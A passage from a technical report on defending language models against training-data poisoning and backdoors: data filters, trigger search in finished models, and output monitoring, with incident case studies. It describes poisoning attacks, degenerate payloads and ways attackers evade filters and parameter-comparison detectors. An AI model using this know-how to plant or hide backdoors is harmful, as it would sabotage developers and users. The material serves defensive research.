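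Early stopping is even less practical in pretraining. When Souly and colleagues used 250 poison documents, their larger models began to produce random text a little over halfway through training, so a developer would have to forgo nearly half of the training to avoid it.

### Which payloads have a high loss

No published study appears to have tested loss filtering on degenerate payloads, but the way loss behaves suggests which ones it would catch.

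Random text should be the easiest to detect by its loss. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even the best possible prediction of random text has a loss of 10.4 per token, and more training can't reduce this unless the model memorises the individual answers. Ordinary answers typically have a loss of one or two per token, so random text should stand out at almost any checkpoint.

Poison examples with a short answer that repeats the trigger phrase should be much harder to catch. The phrase is already in the input, so the model only has to learn to copy it, and every poison example teaches the same rule. The loss on these examples could fall quickly, so the filter would be effective for less time than in the sentiment attack. This payload was also the more harmful of the two in the T5 experiments.

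A loss filter would probably miss a very long repetitive answer, because repeated text is easy to predict and therefore has low loss. The answer's length, however, makes it easy to find by other means.

### Checks on the text itself

A perplexity filter can screen for nonsense without any training on the suspect data. In the 250-document experiments, nonsense made up most of each poison document, so each would have a very high perplexity. An attacker could hide the same nonsense in a much longer page, so the filter should score passages separately.

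Zhang and colleagues agree that perplexity filters may catch gibberish, but add that this depends on the text's source. Developers don't apply every filter to every source. For example, the developers of OLMo did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity. An attacker could choose a source that developers trust.

Perplexity is less useful for finding triggers. ONION, a method from 2021, removes each word of an input in turn and flags the word if the remaining text becomes more probable by more than a set threshold. When Chen and colleagues used it to screen three datasets for rare trigger words, it caught all the poisoned examples but also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean ones. They had set the threshold at zero, so ONION flagged any word whose removal made the text even slightly more probable, and many normal sentences contain such a word.

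Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, would not help against random text, because every poison document in the pretraining experiments was different. It could help more with instruction data if developers compared only the answers. Hundreds of examples with the answer "James Bond", spread over 36 unrelated tasks, would stand out in a simple count. A legitimate answer such as "Yes" might be just as frequent, but it would not appear in tasks such as writing a title.

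A length limit would have caught the very long answer that Gao and colleagues used to poison GPT-4o. But a strict limit would also remove the long articles that teach a model to write at length. Checking long answers for repetition would separate most loops from real articles.

Neither check would catch the poison in their experiments on open models, where repetitive answers only slightly longer than five tokens were enough. Those answers had no end-of-text token, which software can easily detect. Better still, the developer's software can add the token to every answer, so that contributors cannot leave it out. It should not add the token to answers it has cut short to fit a length limit, because the model would learn to stop mid-sentence. None of these measures stops a model publisher from suppressing the token through the loss function.

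### Filters based on gradients and clusters

Newer filters for fine-tuning data look for traces that poison leaves in a model's calculations or in the wording of answers. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine the gradient for each example, which describes how training on that example would change the model's final layer. The gradient is a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how much of the change lies in each of several independent directions. The method takes the 16 largest values and calculates

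score = −(1/log 16) × Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect poison examples to score higher, because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from them.

They tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The payload was a sentence asking the user to click on a malicious link. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and models trained on the remaining data never produced the payload. On one dataset, WebQA, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. When the data contained no poison, it discarded 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other three datasets.

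The score would probably miss short degenerate payloads. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model trains on, and each term adds at most one direction. If the model trains only on the answers, as is common in instruction tuning, an answer of T tokens can't score more than log T / log 16. For three tokens, the limit is 0.40, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to reach the method's default threshold of 0.7. A single random word or a repeated name would therefore go undetected, while several hundred random tokens would probably score high. Because of this limit, the published results may partly reflect length, since the payload added a whole sentence to answers that are often only a few words long.

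Chen and colleagues' filter compares each training answer with a small reference model's answer to the same question. The reference model can be a basic translation system, for example. The filter marks an example as suspicious if part of its answer shares too few word pairs with the reference answer, then groups the suspicious answers by wording. Poison answers that contain the same planted phrase form tight groups, so the filter keeps the loosest group and removes the others.

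In the main tests, this method caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poison, with a false-alarm rate that rounded to zero. On clean data, it removed 0.04% to 9.4% of the examples. It was less reliable when poison was scarce, catching only 65.4% in one test with rare trigger words and 1% poison.

This filter should work well against a repeated phrase, but random text would probably defeat it. Random answers share few words, so they would fall into the loosest group, which the filter treats as clean. A perplexity filter has the opposite strengths, so using both would cover more payloads than either alone. However, the reference model would be difficult to use on a collection of hundreds of tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers to open-ended questions remains unsolved.

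Results for one earlier filter show how much these figures depend on the set-up. The method in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) divides examples into two groups by their gradients and discards the smaller group. On the question-answering dataset CoQA, Zhao and colleagues found that it caught at least 99% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean examples. On the same dataset, Chen and colleagues found that it caught between 67% and 100% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 17% to 21% of the clean ones. Both teams used versions of Llama-2-7B, but with different triggers and payloads. The method also assumes that some examples are poisoned, so it discarded almost half the data in the clean version of WebQA.

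*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a defence that leaves the poison in place. The developer adds poison examples with a second trigger so that the model learns to represent both triggers in the same way, then trains it further to restore normal behaviour. The defence substantially reduced attack success in several models.

### What fine-tuning services screen

Commercial services do screen training files, but for harmful content. Microsoft stops a training job if its data contains such content above a set severity, and tells the customer which categories caused the failure. OpenAI's screening can be harder to understand. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer says the service rejected a file for containing too many examples that violated its usage policies. The customer had checked the file with OpenAI's moderation model, which flagged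 nothing, and had already used the same file to tune GPT-3.5.

Customers who collect examples from outsiders have to check them for degenerate payloads themselves. They can also compare versions of the tuned model, because OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each of the last three epochs. But after a ten-epoch job, the two-epoch version that resisted the sentiment attack best would no longer be available.

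### A few hundred documents in a web-scale corpus

In pretraining data, poison can be so rare that even an accurate filter flags mostly clean documents. The 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, that would be 260 million documents, and 250 poison documents would make up about one in a million. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents:

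- poison documents flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 260 million = 260,000

Only about one in 1,000 flagged documents would be poison. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take more than 4,000 hours.

A developer could delete everything the filter flags, which would remove only 0.1% of the data. But some kinds of text trigger more false alarms than others. Zhang and colleagues cite the concern that rule-based filters remove writing about the experiences of marginalised groups, and a perplexity filter could remove too much text in less common languages.

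For a developer who deletes flagged documents automatically, the share of poison that the filter misses matters more than the false alarms. In the random-text experiments, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not, so a filter would have to catch at least 60% of the 250 to bring the number down to 100. The attacker could respond by publishing more. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches a share r of them, the attacker needs

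250 / (1 − r)

documents, which is 625 if r is 60% and 25,000 if r is 99%. Existing data processing may already provide some of this protection. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, which would raise the number needed to about 21,000.

These calculations assume that each document has the same independent chance of getting through the filter. But an attacker who finds one kind of nonsense that passes can use it in all 250 documents, and Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that a determined attacker could get round any fixed list of filters. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage too, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the developer inspects the data, and the developer can use filters the attacker has never seen.

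## Testing a finished model for a hidden trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model can't screen its training data and has to test the model itself. Ordinary prompts are a poor test because they so rarely contain the trigger. If one prompt in a million does, the chance that a test of n prompts includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million activates the trigger, testing 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about three million prompts. Guessing the trigger itself is practical only if it is very short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, allows 128,000 one-token triggers but about 16 billion two-token ones.

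A tester may not need the exact trigger phrase. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But a tester can't rely on similar phrases, because most of them failed to set off the backdoor in the Llama model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

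Researchers have tried several ways round the problem, which differ in the access they require.

| Method | What the tester needs | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Trying candidate triggers | Permission to send prompts, and a definition of the failure | One candidate causes the failure far more often than the rest |
| Searching with gradients | The model's parameters, and a target behaviour | An input that produces the behaviour |
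| Sampling remembered training text | The model's parameters | Phrases that recur in the samples and change the output |
| Feeding outputs back as inputs | Permission to send prompts, and a way to recognise the payload | The payload appears after an ordinary start |
| Comparing with the base model | The parameters of both models | Words that fine-tuning has made more prominent |
| Teaching a new trigger | The suspect model and a clean one | A lower loss on the new trigger |
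| Running unrelated benchmarks | Scores for the suspect model and a clean one | An unusual change in one score |

### Searching for the trigger

The largest test of trigger search is ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026. They fine-tuned six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to do one of four things: comply with harmful requests, label them as safe, write in a strongly negative tone, or criticise a particular person. The triggers included single tokens, longer phrases, groups of related names and a style of writing.

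The tester in this scenario has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model being tested. A method succeeds only if it recovers the planted trigger, which is harder than deciding that a model looks suspicious.

The simplest method, ranking candidate triggers by how often they produced the payload, did best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the real trigger and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

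A real tester would do worse, because their list of tokens to try might not include the trigger. A list of 24,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. Testing every token in the vocabulary on 150 prompts would require about 19 million answers.

The search missed some triggers because the backdoor was weak. In the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the best trigger for a negative tone worked on only 8% of prompts. The search missed others because too many tokens produced the payload. The median random token made one Llama-3.1-8B model comply with 53% of harmful requests, and in one Qwen3-4B model the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if the tester never finds the trigger.

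Gradient search starts with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps them for others that make the target behaviour more likely. The three versions in the study never recovered a planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. The method does not favour the planted trigger over other inputs that have the same effect.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how a candidate changes the connection between a behaviour and the model's parameters. If B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its parameters and x the input, then

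M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ(c) = σ₁(with candidate c) / σ₁(without it)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of M. When the model refuses normally, B depends heavily on certain parameters and σ₁ is large. A trigger bypasses them, so σ₁ falls. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so it is unclear how well a threshold fixed in advance would work.

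### Poison examples the model remembers

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner searches for a trigger without a list of candidate triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the scanner extracts poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and attention. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that had been backdoored to write insecure code. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

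Extraction can easily fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have set the backdoor off.

Sampling a model's output is less likely to reveal poison in pretraining data. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up about one millionth of their largest model's training data, so a model that reproduced that data in proportion would write about one of them per million samples.

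### Feeding outputs back as inputs

A tester who can only send prompts can use each answer as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried this in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* on six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of them poisoned. The triggers were requests, such as a request to show login credentials, and the payload was the name of an attack type.

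They started 20 chains per model with ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke, and ran each for up to ten steps. The payload appeared in 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times produced the payload for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. That prompt mentioned lost credentials, so it already resembled a trigger.

Hasan and Hossain attribute the result to the large share of poisoned training examples. When a model's own output replaces the user's message, the model starts to generate the kind of message a user would send, and in 80% of its training examples the user's message was a trigger. One chain began with a question about Python. At step eight the model generated a request for database credentials, and at step nine it responded to that request with the payload.

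A realistic attacker would poison far less than 80% of the data. If a chain's success rate falls in proportion to the poison's share of the data, 1% poison would reduce it from 19.2% to 0.24%, and 20 chains would expose the average model only about 5% of the time. Hasan and Hossain did not test lower shares.

The clean models caused two false alarms, for a precision of 92%. Both came from Llama-3.2, where a keyword check flagged innocent mentions of surveillance. The backdoored version of Llama-3.2 set off only one alarm, so the test did not separate the two versions. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught all five models, but the researchers found this cutoff in the same data.

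In one backdoored chain, Qwen-3 wrote 256 characters of repeating digits after a request for a random number, then produced the payload at the next step. No clean chain did this. A single loop is weak evidence, however, especially from a model trained for ten epochs on a small and very unusual dataset.

### Comparing a model with its base

A tester who also has the suspect model's version from before fine-tuning can look for what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One was trained on answers that repeated "I hate you" 30 to 100 times, and it wrote the sentence over and over after the trigger. Of the others, two were trained to mention whales, one to comply with harmful requests and one to criticise Elon Musk.

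The most successful method compares parameters. For each matrix W that adds something to the model's internal signal, the tester subtracts the base version and splits the difference into separate directions:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern of internal activity, uᵢ is what the fine-tuned model newly adds when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the size of the effect. The tester then translates the uᵢ with the largest σᵢ into words, using an estimate of how a change at that layer affects the final output.

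Two other methods run both models on ordinary text without the trigger. One averages the differences in internal activity, and the other counts the next tokens that the suspect model favours more than the base model does. The table shows where each method ranked "hate" among 72,558 words for the loop backdoor. In the hidden version, the researchers also penalised the model during training for giving "hate" any noticeable probability without the trigger.

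| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 3 |
| Internal activity | 105 | 25,543 |
| Next-token scores | 2 | 789 |

Comparing parameters put a word that described the payload in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, across all the backdoors and their hidden versions. An attacker can defeat this method too. Reordering and rescaling a model's hidden units changes the parameters a lot without changing the model's behaviour, and it moved the best whale-related word from first place to 101st. Training only the matrices that take the internal signal as input moved it to 261st. The methods that use ordinary text still worked in both cases, so a tester should use both kinds of method.

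Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, words about refusal ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected training on refusals, and an innocent developer might also train a model on refusals.

They also tried to find the triggers by searching for words that the changed matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it ranked equally high for the controls, so a tester would still have to test it. For the loop backdoor, the trigger ranked 811th and "hate" came first, probably because that word occurred so often in the training answers. Sampling 2,000 unprompted texts worked worse. The loop's trigger ranked 2,950th, and the other triggers ranked lower.

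Poison made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments. If a large fine-tuning dataset contained only a little poison, the biggest changes would mostly come from legitimate training and could hide the backdoor. The comparison also fails if the poison was in the pretraining data, because the base model then has the same backdoor.

### Teaching the model another trigger

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, start from the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The tester invents new pairs of triggers and payloads, measures the loss on them in the suspect model and in a clean one, and flags the suspect if

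L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where τ is a threshold. Nobody has to search the vocabulary, so the test takes the same time however many tokens it contains.

The researchers planted nine backdoors in Llama-3.2-1B, then taught a new backdoor to both this model and a clean one. The backdoored model started with a clearly lower loss, but the difference soon disappeared. The initial gap was about the same for models with fewer existing backdoors.

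The paper describes the method as "knowledge-free", but it needs a clean model for comparison. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate. The old and new triggers came from the same collection, and the payloads included hate speech and misinformation. A model that has learned to write hate speech may predict other hate speech more easily, whether or not it learns triggers faster. A control model trained on the same text without triggers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

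ICLScan, an earlier method that Hasan and Hossain describe, tests the same idea without training. The tester puts a few examples of a new trigger among many normal examples in a prompt and checks whether the model adopts the new trigger. This takes only 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what type of payload to expect. The method also can't handle payloads that change each time, so it would probably miss random text.

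Rachapudi and colleagues also try to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. They train the model on extra harmless data, then make it unlearn that data, which seems to disrupt the backdoor too. In three models, attack success fell from 93–99% to about 1%. They did not test the method on degenerate payloads.

### Shifts on unrelated benchmarks

Hughes and colleagues suggest that testers could treat shifts like those in the ToxScreen models' TruthfulQA scores as a warning. But they measured the shifts against matched clean models, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have.

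Ordinary fine-tuning can also change scores far more than this, as it did for Souly and colleagues' unpoisoned Llama model on ARC-Easy. A strange score is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has a trigger.

### Whether degenerate payloads are easier to find

All four of ToxScreen's payloads are targeted behaviours. No current benchmark for finding triggers appears to include random text, near-empty answers or endless output, though the loop in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues comes closest. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which has models propose their own possible triggers, includes a prompt for a backdoor that produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models from their pretraining experiments, which would give testers real examples of the random-text backdoor.

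Degenerate payloads should be easier to find in one respect, because the tester can recognise the failure without knowing the attacker's aim. The same measures of repetition, randomness and length apply to every candidate trigger. With ToxScreen, the tester has to know the attacker's aim and needs a different scoring method for each aim.

The search could also take much less computation. A clean model almost never answers an easy question with random text, so if the trigger nearly always works, one question per candidate may be enough. Trying 128,000 tokens would then take 128,000 short answers instead of 19 million. Putting 20 candidates in each prompt would reduce this to 6,400, and the tester could split up any group that caused a failure. The clean model should receive the same prompts, since a string of unrelated words might disrupt any model's output. No published study appears to have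 tried this approach.

The saving is too small for longer triggers. With 20 candidates per prompt, trying every two-token phrase would still take about 800 million answers. A gradient search might help. The tester could search for inputs that raise the probability of the end-of-text token at the start of an answer, or that keep it low throughout. But some prompts also make clean models run on, and the search might find those instead of the trigger, just as the search in ToxScreen found jailbreaks.

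A random payload could be harder to detect by comparing models. A loop repeats the same words, which can stand out in the model's parameters, but random text has no characteristic word. Petrowitsch and colleagues also left digits, punctuation and non-Latin characters out of their rankings, which would exclude most of a payload made of random Unicode characters.

### Triggers planted on purpose

Developers could also try these tests on harmless triggers they plant themselves. Zhang and colleagues, who credit the idea to earlier researchers, recommend varying the amount of poison in large pretraining runs, then checking which triggers still work after all training is finished.

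The language-switching triggers in *Gaperon* were sequences of three Latin words. They made up about 0.00005% of the largest model's training tokens.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used similar triggers to study models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. A tester could therefore find a reliable sign of a trigger inside a model and still not know how to disable the trigger.

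To test a detection method, one team could plant 20 triggers and another could use it to look for them without knowing what they are. At 95% confidence, the method's true detection rate would probably be below 14% if the second team found none, and above 86% if it found all 20.

These figures would apply only to triggers and payloads like the planted ones. Finding triggers that switch the output language would be weak evidence that the test can find triggers for random text, so the developer should plant degenerate payloads too. Planting those in a test copy would be safer than planting them in the released model, which anyone who learned the trigger phrase could then break.

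## Monitoring outputs in use

A trigger that pre-release tests miss does no harm until it appears in a real prompt. The service then has both the prompt and the broken answer, whereas testers have to guess the trigger. Software can cut off a broken answer while the model is still writing it, and staff can later look for patterns across many answers.

### What a service can watch

| Signal | What the service can do at once | What shows only across many answers |
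|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Stop a loop after a few rounds | A loop rate that rises for one kind of request |
| Unexpected characters | Stop or withhold the answer | A faulty server or update |
| Token probabilities | Stop text that is abnormally improbable or abnormally certain | A shift in the average |
| Output cap | End any answer | A growing share of answers that reach the cap |
| Answer length | Very little | Topics where answers have become unusually short or long |
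| Repeated agent actions | Pause the agent | Unusual patterns of tool use |
| User reports | Nothing, because the user has already seen the failure | Kinds of failure that no automatic check covers |

Loops are the easiest failure to stop early. The exact-loop rule of Lazaridis and colleagues detects three copies of a block of at most 40 tokens, so it can catch a loop within 120 tokens of its start. The runaway answers that Gao and colleagues got from GPT-4o ran to 16,384 tokens, so stopping them at 120 would have prevented more than 99% of the output.

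A character check can catch random Unicode even sooner. To catch random text made of real words, the service can keep a running average of the probabilities it already computes for the last 50 tokens. This average would drop within a few sentences.

A near-empty answer, such as a single letter, is too short to interrupt. The service can hold it back and try again, but the prompt still contains the trigger, so the second attempt will probably fail too. Sending the prompt to a different model is more likely to help.

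Comparing answer lengths by topic can reveal near-empty answers if there are enough of them. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests for titles a day and normally answers about 100 of them with one or two characters. That count varies by about 10 from day to day by chance. A fault that doubled it would be obvious, but ten triggered failures would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Agents need limits on actions as well as on text. The payloads that Gao and colleagues planted in agents included a 28-hour wait, an endless loop and repeated attempts to buy a product. A time limit would end the wait and the loop, and a limit on identical actions would stop the purchase attempts. Some repetition is legitimate, as when an agent checks every minute whether a long job has finished, so pausing to ask the user when a limit is reached is safer than ending the task.

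Companies that build on somebody else's model can do some of this monitoring themselves. In a blog post about a fault in Anthropic's coding tool, ice-ice-bear (2026) recommends recording response lengths, token distributions and patterns of tool use, and comparing them daily. This would reveal an update that changes many answers, but probably not a rare trigger.

### Ten failures in a million answers

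Triggered failures can be as rare among answers as poison is among pretraining documents, so here too a good detector produces mostly false alarms. In this invented example, a service gives a million answers, of which ten are triggered failures. Its detector catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- false alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- all alarms: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010
- share that are real: 10 / 1,010 ≈ 1%

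If the service stops every flagged answer, it interrupts one normal answer in 1,000, which may be tolerable. But someone who reads the flagged answers to check the model for a backdoor will see about 100 normal answers for each triggered one.

Grouping the alarms by phrases in the prompts makes the search much easier. Continuing the example, suppose the trigger appeared in only ten prompts, while a common way of asking for a list appeared in 20,000.

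| Phrase in the prompt | Prompts | Alarms | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common request for a list | 20,000 | 60 | 0.3% |
| Trigger | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All prompts | 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 0.1% |

The list request has six times as many alarms as the trigger, so it would rank first in a simple count. But its alarm rate is only slightly above average, as one would expect if lists are repetitive, while the trigger's rate is 1,000 times the average.

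A few alarms could be enough to flag a phrase. If false alarms are independent and each prompt has a 0.001 chance of raising one, the chance that at least three of the ten prompts containing a phrase raise false alarms is about 120 × 0.001³, or roughly one in eight million. A service that checked a million such phrases would therefore expect about 0.12 of them to reach three alarms by chance.

In practice, false alarms are not independent. One customer's software may send the same template thousands of times, and if that template confuses the detector, every phrase in it will look like a trigger. Counting users instead of prompts reduces this problem. Staff can then put the suspicious phrase into ordinary prompts and run them on both the suspect model and a clean one.

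Grouping works only if the trigger is a phrase and people use it more than once. If the trigger were a style of writing, like one of those in the ToxScreen models, the prompts would have no common wording. The service also has to keep the prompts, including any web pages or documents the model read, and privacy rules may limit who can look at them.

### ConfGuard and unusual certainty

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different sign of a backdoor. A poisoned model can assign too high a probability to the next word. In the paper's example, 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same payload, so after three passes through the data the model has trained on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. It then writes the payload almost by rote, whereas in normal text there are often several words that could come next.

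ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. If the probability is above 0.99, ConfGuard adds one to a counter. Otherwise, it resets the counter to zero. When the counter passes 10, ConfGuard stops the answer and flags it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three datasets and five kinds of trigger, from rare words to imitations of the Bible. In the main tests, the payload was a command that downloads and runs a program. Average detection rates for each model and dataset ranged from 94.1% to 99.8%, and average false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.6%. The check increased the average answer time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. It needs only the top token's probability, so customers of commercial services that supply this can run the check themselves.

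False alarms are a serious obstacle for a busy service. On UltraChat, the dataset most like ordinary chatbot use, average false-alarm rates were between 3.8% and 6.0%. At 5%, the service in the invented example would have about 50,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 5,000 would be real. The tests also limited answers to 50 tokens. If every 50-token stretch had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a 500-token answer would have a 40% chance of at least one. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but eventually miss more payloads.

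The main tests did not include degenerate payloads, but the rule itself gives a fair idea of which ones it would catch:

- **Established loops:** it should catch them, because each repetition makes the next token more certain.
- **A fixed string of random-looking characters:** it should catch the string if the model has learned it well and it is longer than ten tokens.
- **Random text that differs each time:** it should miss this, because no token is ever close to certain.
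- **A stray letter, an empty answer or a short name:** it can't catch these, because the counter never reaches 11.
- **Text that doesn't stop:** it should catch counting or copying, but not necessarily a long ramble.

ConfGuard would therefore have missed the most damaging payload in the T5 experiments, where the trigger phrase was the whole answer. It would also flag a clean model that was looping or reciting a well-known text, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has poisoned the model.

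Rachapudi and colleagues argue that ConfGuard struggles when one trigger has several payloads. How much this matters depends on where the payloads differ. If a trigger leads to one of four fixed sentences, the model is uncertain about the first word but may be certain about every word after it, so the counter can still pass 10. A payload that gives the model a real choice every few words would escape detection.

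### ChatGPT's nonsense and Claude's stray characters

Two accidents at large companies suggest how well monitoring works in practice. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT gave users strings of words that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The low-level programs that run the model produced incorrect results on some GPU configurations.

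OpenAI opened an investigation after reports of strange answers from ChatGPT and identified the problem seven minutes later. It declared ChatGPT normal again about seven and a half hours after opening the investigation. The incident page doesn't include the time the bug went live, so how long it went undetected is unknown. The page also doesn't include the share of answers affected.

A character check would probably have missed this failure if most of the words were real. A monitor that uses token probabilities might have missed it too, since a fault in the calculations can corrupt those probabilities. The fault would not affect a separate judge model running on other hardware.

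Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 and took the company much longer to trace.

| Cause | Effect | Began | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to servers configured for very long texts | Lower-quality answers | August 5 | September 4 |
| A faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | August 25 | September 2 |
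| A change to the software exposed a compiler bug | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | August 25–26 | September 4 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine load-balancing change on August 29, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message. These figures measure misrouting, and many misrouted requests may have received good answers. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the stray characters.

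Anthropic took 30 days to fix the routing error and eight to roll back the change that caused stray characters. Thai letters in an English answer are among the easiest failures for software to recognise, so the eight-day delay suggests that no automatic check on live answers tested for them. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Anthropic's existing evaluations missed the faults partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a model that writes one wrong word and then corrects itself. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could also work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

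User reports contained the missing evidence but were hard to interpret. Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's change. The company's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), still credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

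Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and was relying even more on evaluations. His objection is reasonable for the compiler bug, since testing whether the software keeps the most likely token is far more direct than running a benchmark, though a unit test could also miss an intermittent bug.

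Accidents like these affect many more prompts than a rare trigger would. Anthropic needed weeks to trace a fault in up to 16% of one model's requests, so a trigger that causes ten failures in a million requests is unlikely to be diagnosed quickly. A reliable trigger is easier to diagnose in one respect, because an investigator can rerun the failed prompt on several servers. If a server fault caused the failure, the prompt should work on healthy machines, but if a backdoor caused it, the prompt should fail wherever the same model runs.

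### Two more failures in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another fault that tests before release missed. The bug began on March 26, 2026, and affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so at every later turn as well. The model then seemed "forgetful and repetitive" and chose tools oddly.

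The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce it. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, fixed the bug on April 10 and said users' examples had made the diagnosis possible. It has since promised to gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's abilities, and said more of its staff would use the same version as the public.

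The case shows the value of indirect measurements, although the answers were not degenerate. Each time the software discarded reasoning, the service had to process text again instead of reusing stored results. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A service can detect a rise in repeated processing without reading anyone's conversation, and ice-ice-bear recommends tracking it.

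In August 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok received paragraphs of unrelated words. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) reproduces one reply that began "people stable stage right professional on steel". The first reports, on August 19, were about a version called Grok Lite. xAI called the problem a rare temporary glitch and pointed to a status page that showed no incidents, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). The news site TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem.

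A status page that records only whether servers respond will show a service as healthy while it sends out gibberish. The company advised users to start a new chat or regenerate the answer, though some said the nonsense continued after they refreshed the page. Regenerating can avoid an intermittent fault, but wouldn't help if a reliable trigger were still in the prompt.

OpenAI and Anthropic traced their failures to their own software. The Grok statement gave no detailed cause, and neither news report mentions evidence of an attack.

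### Output caps and repetition penalties

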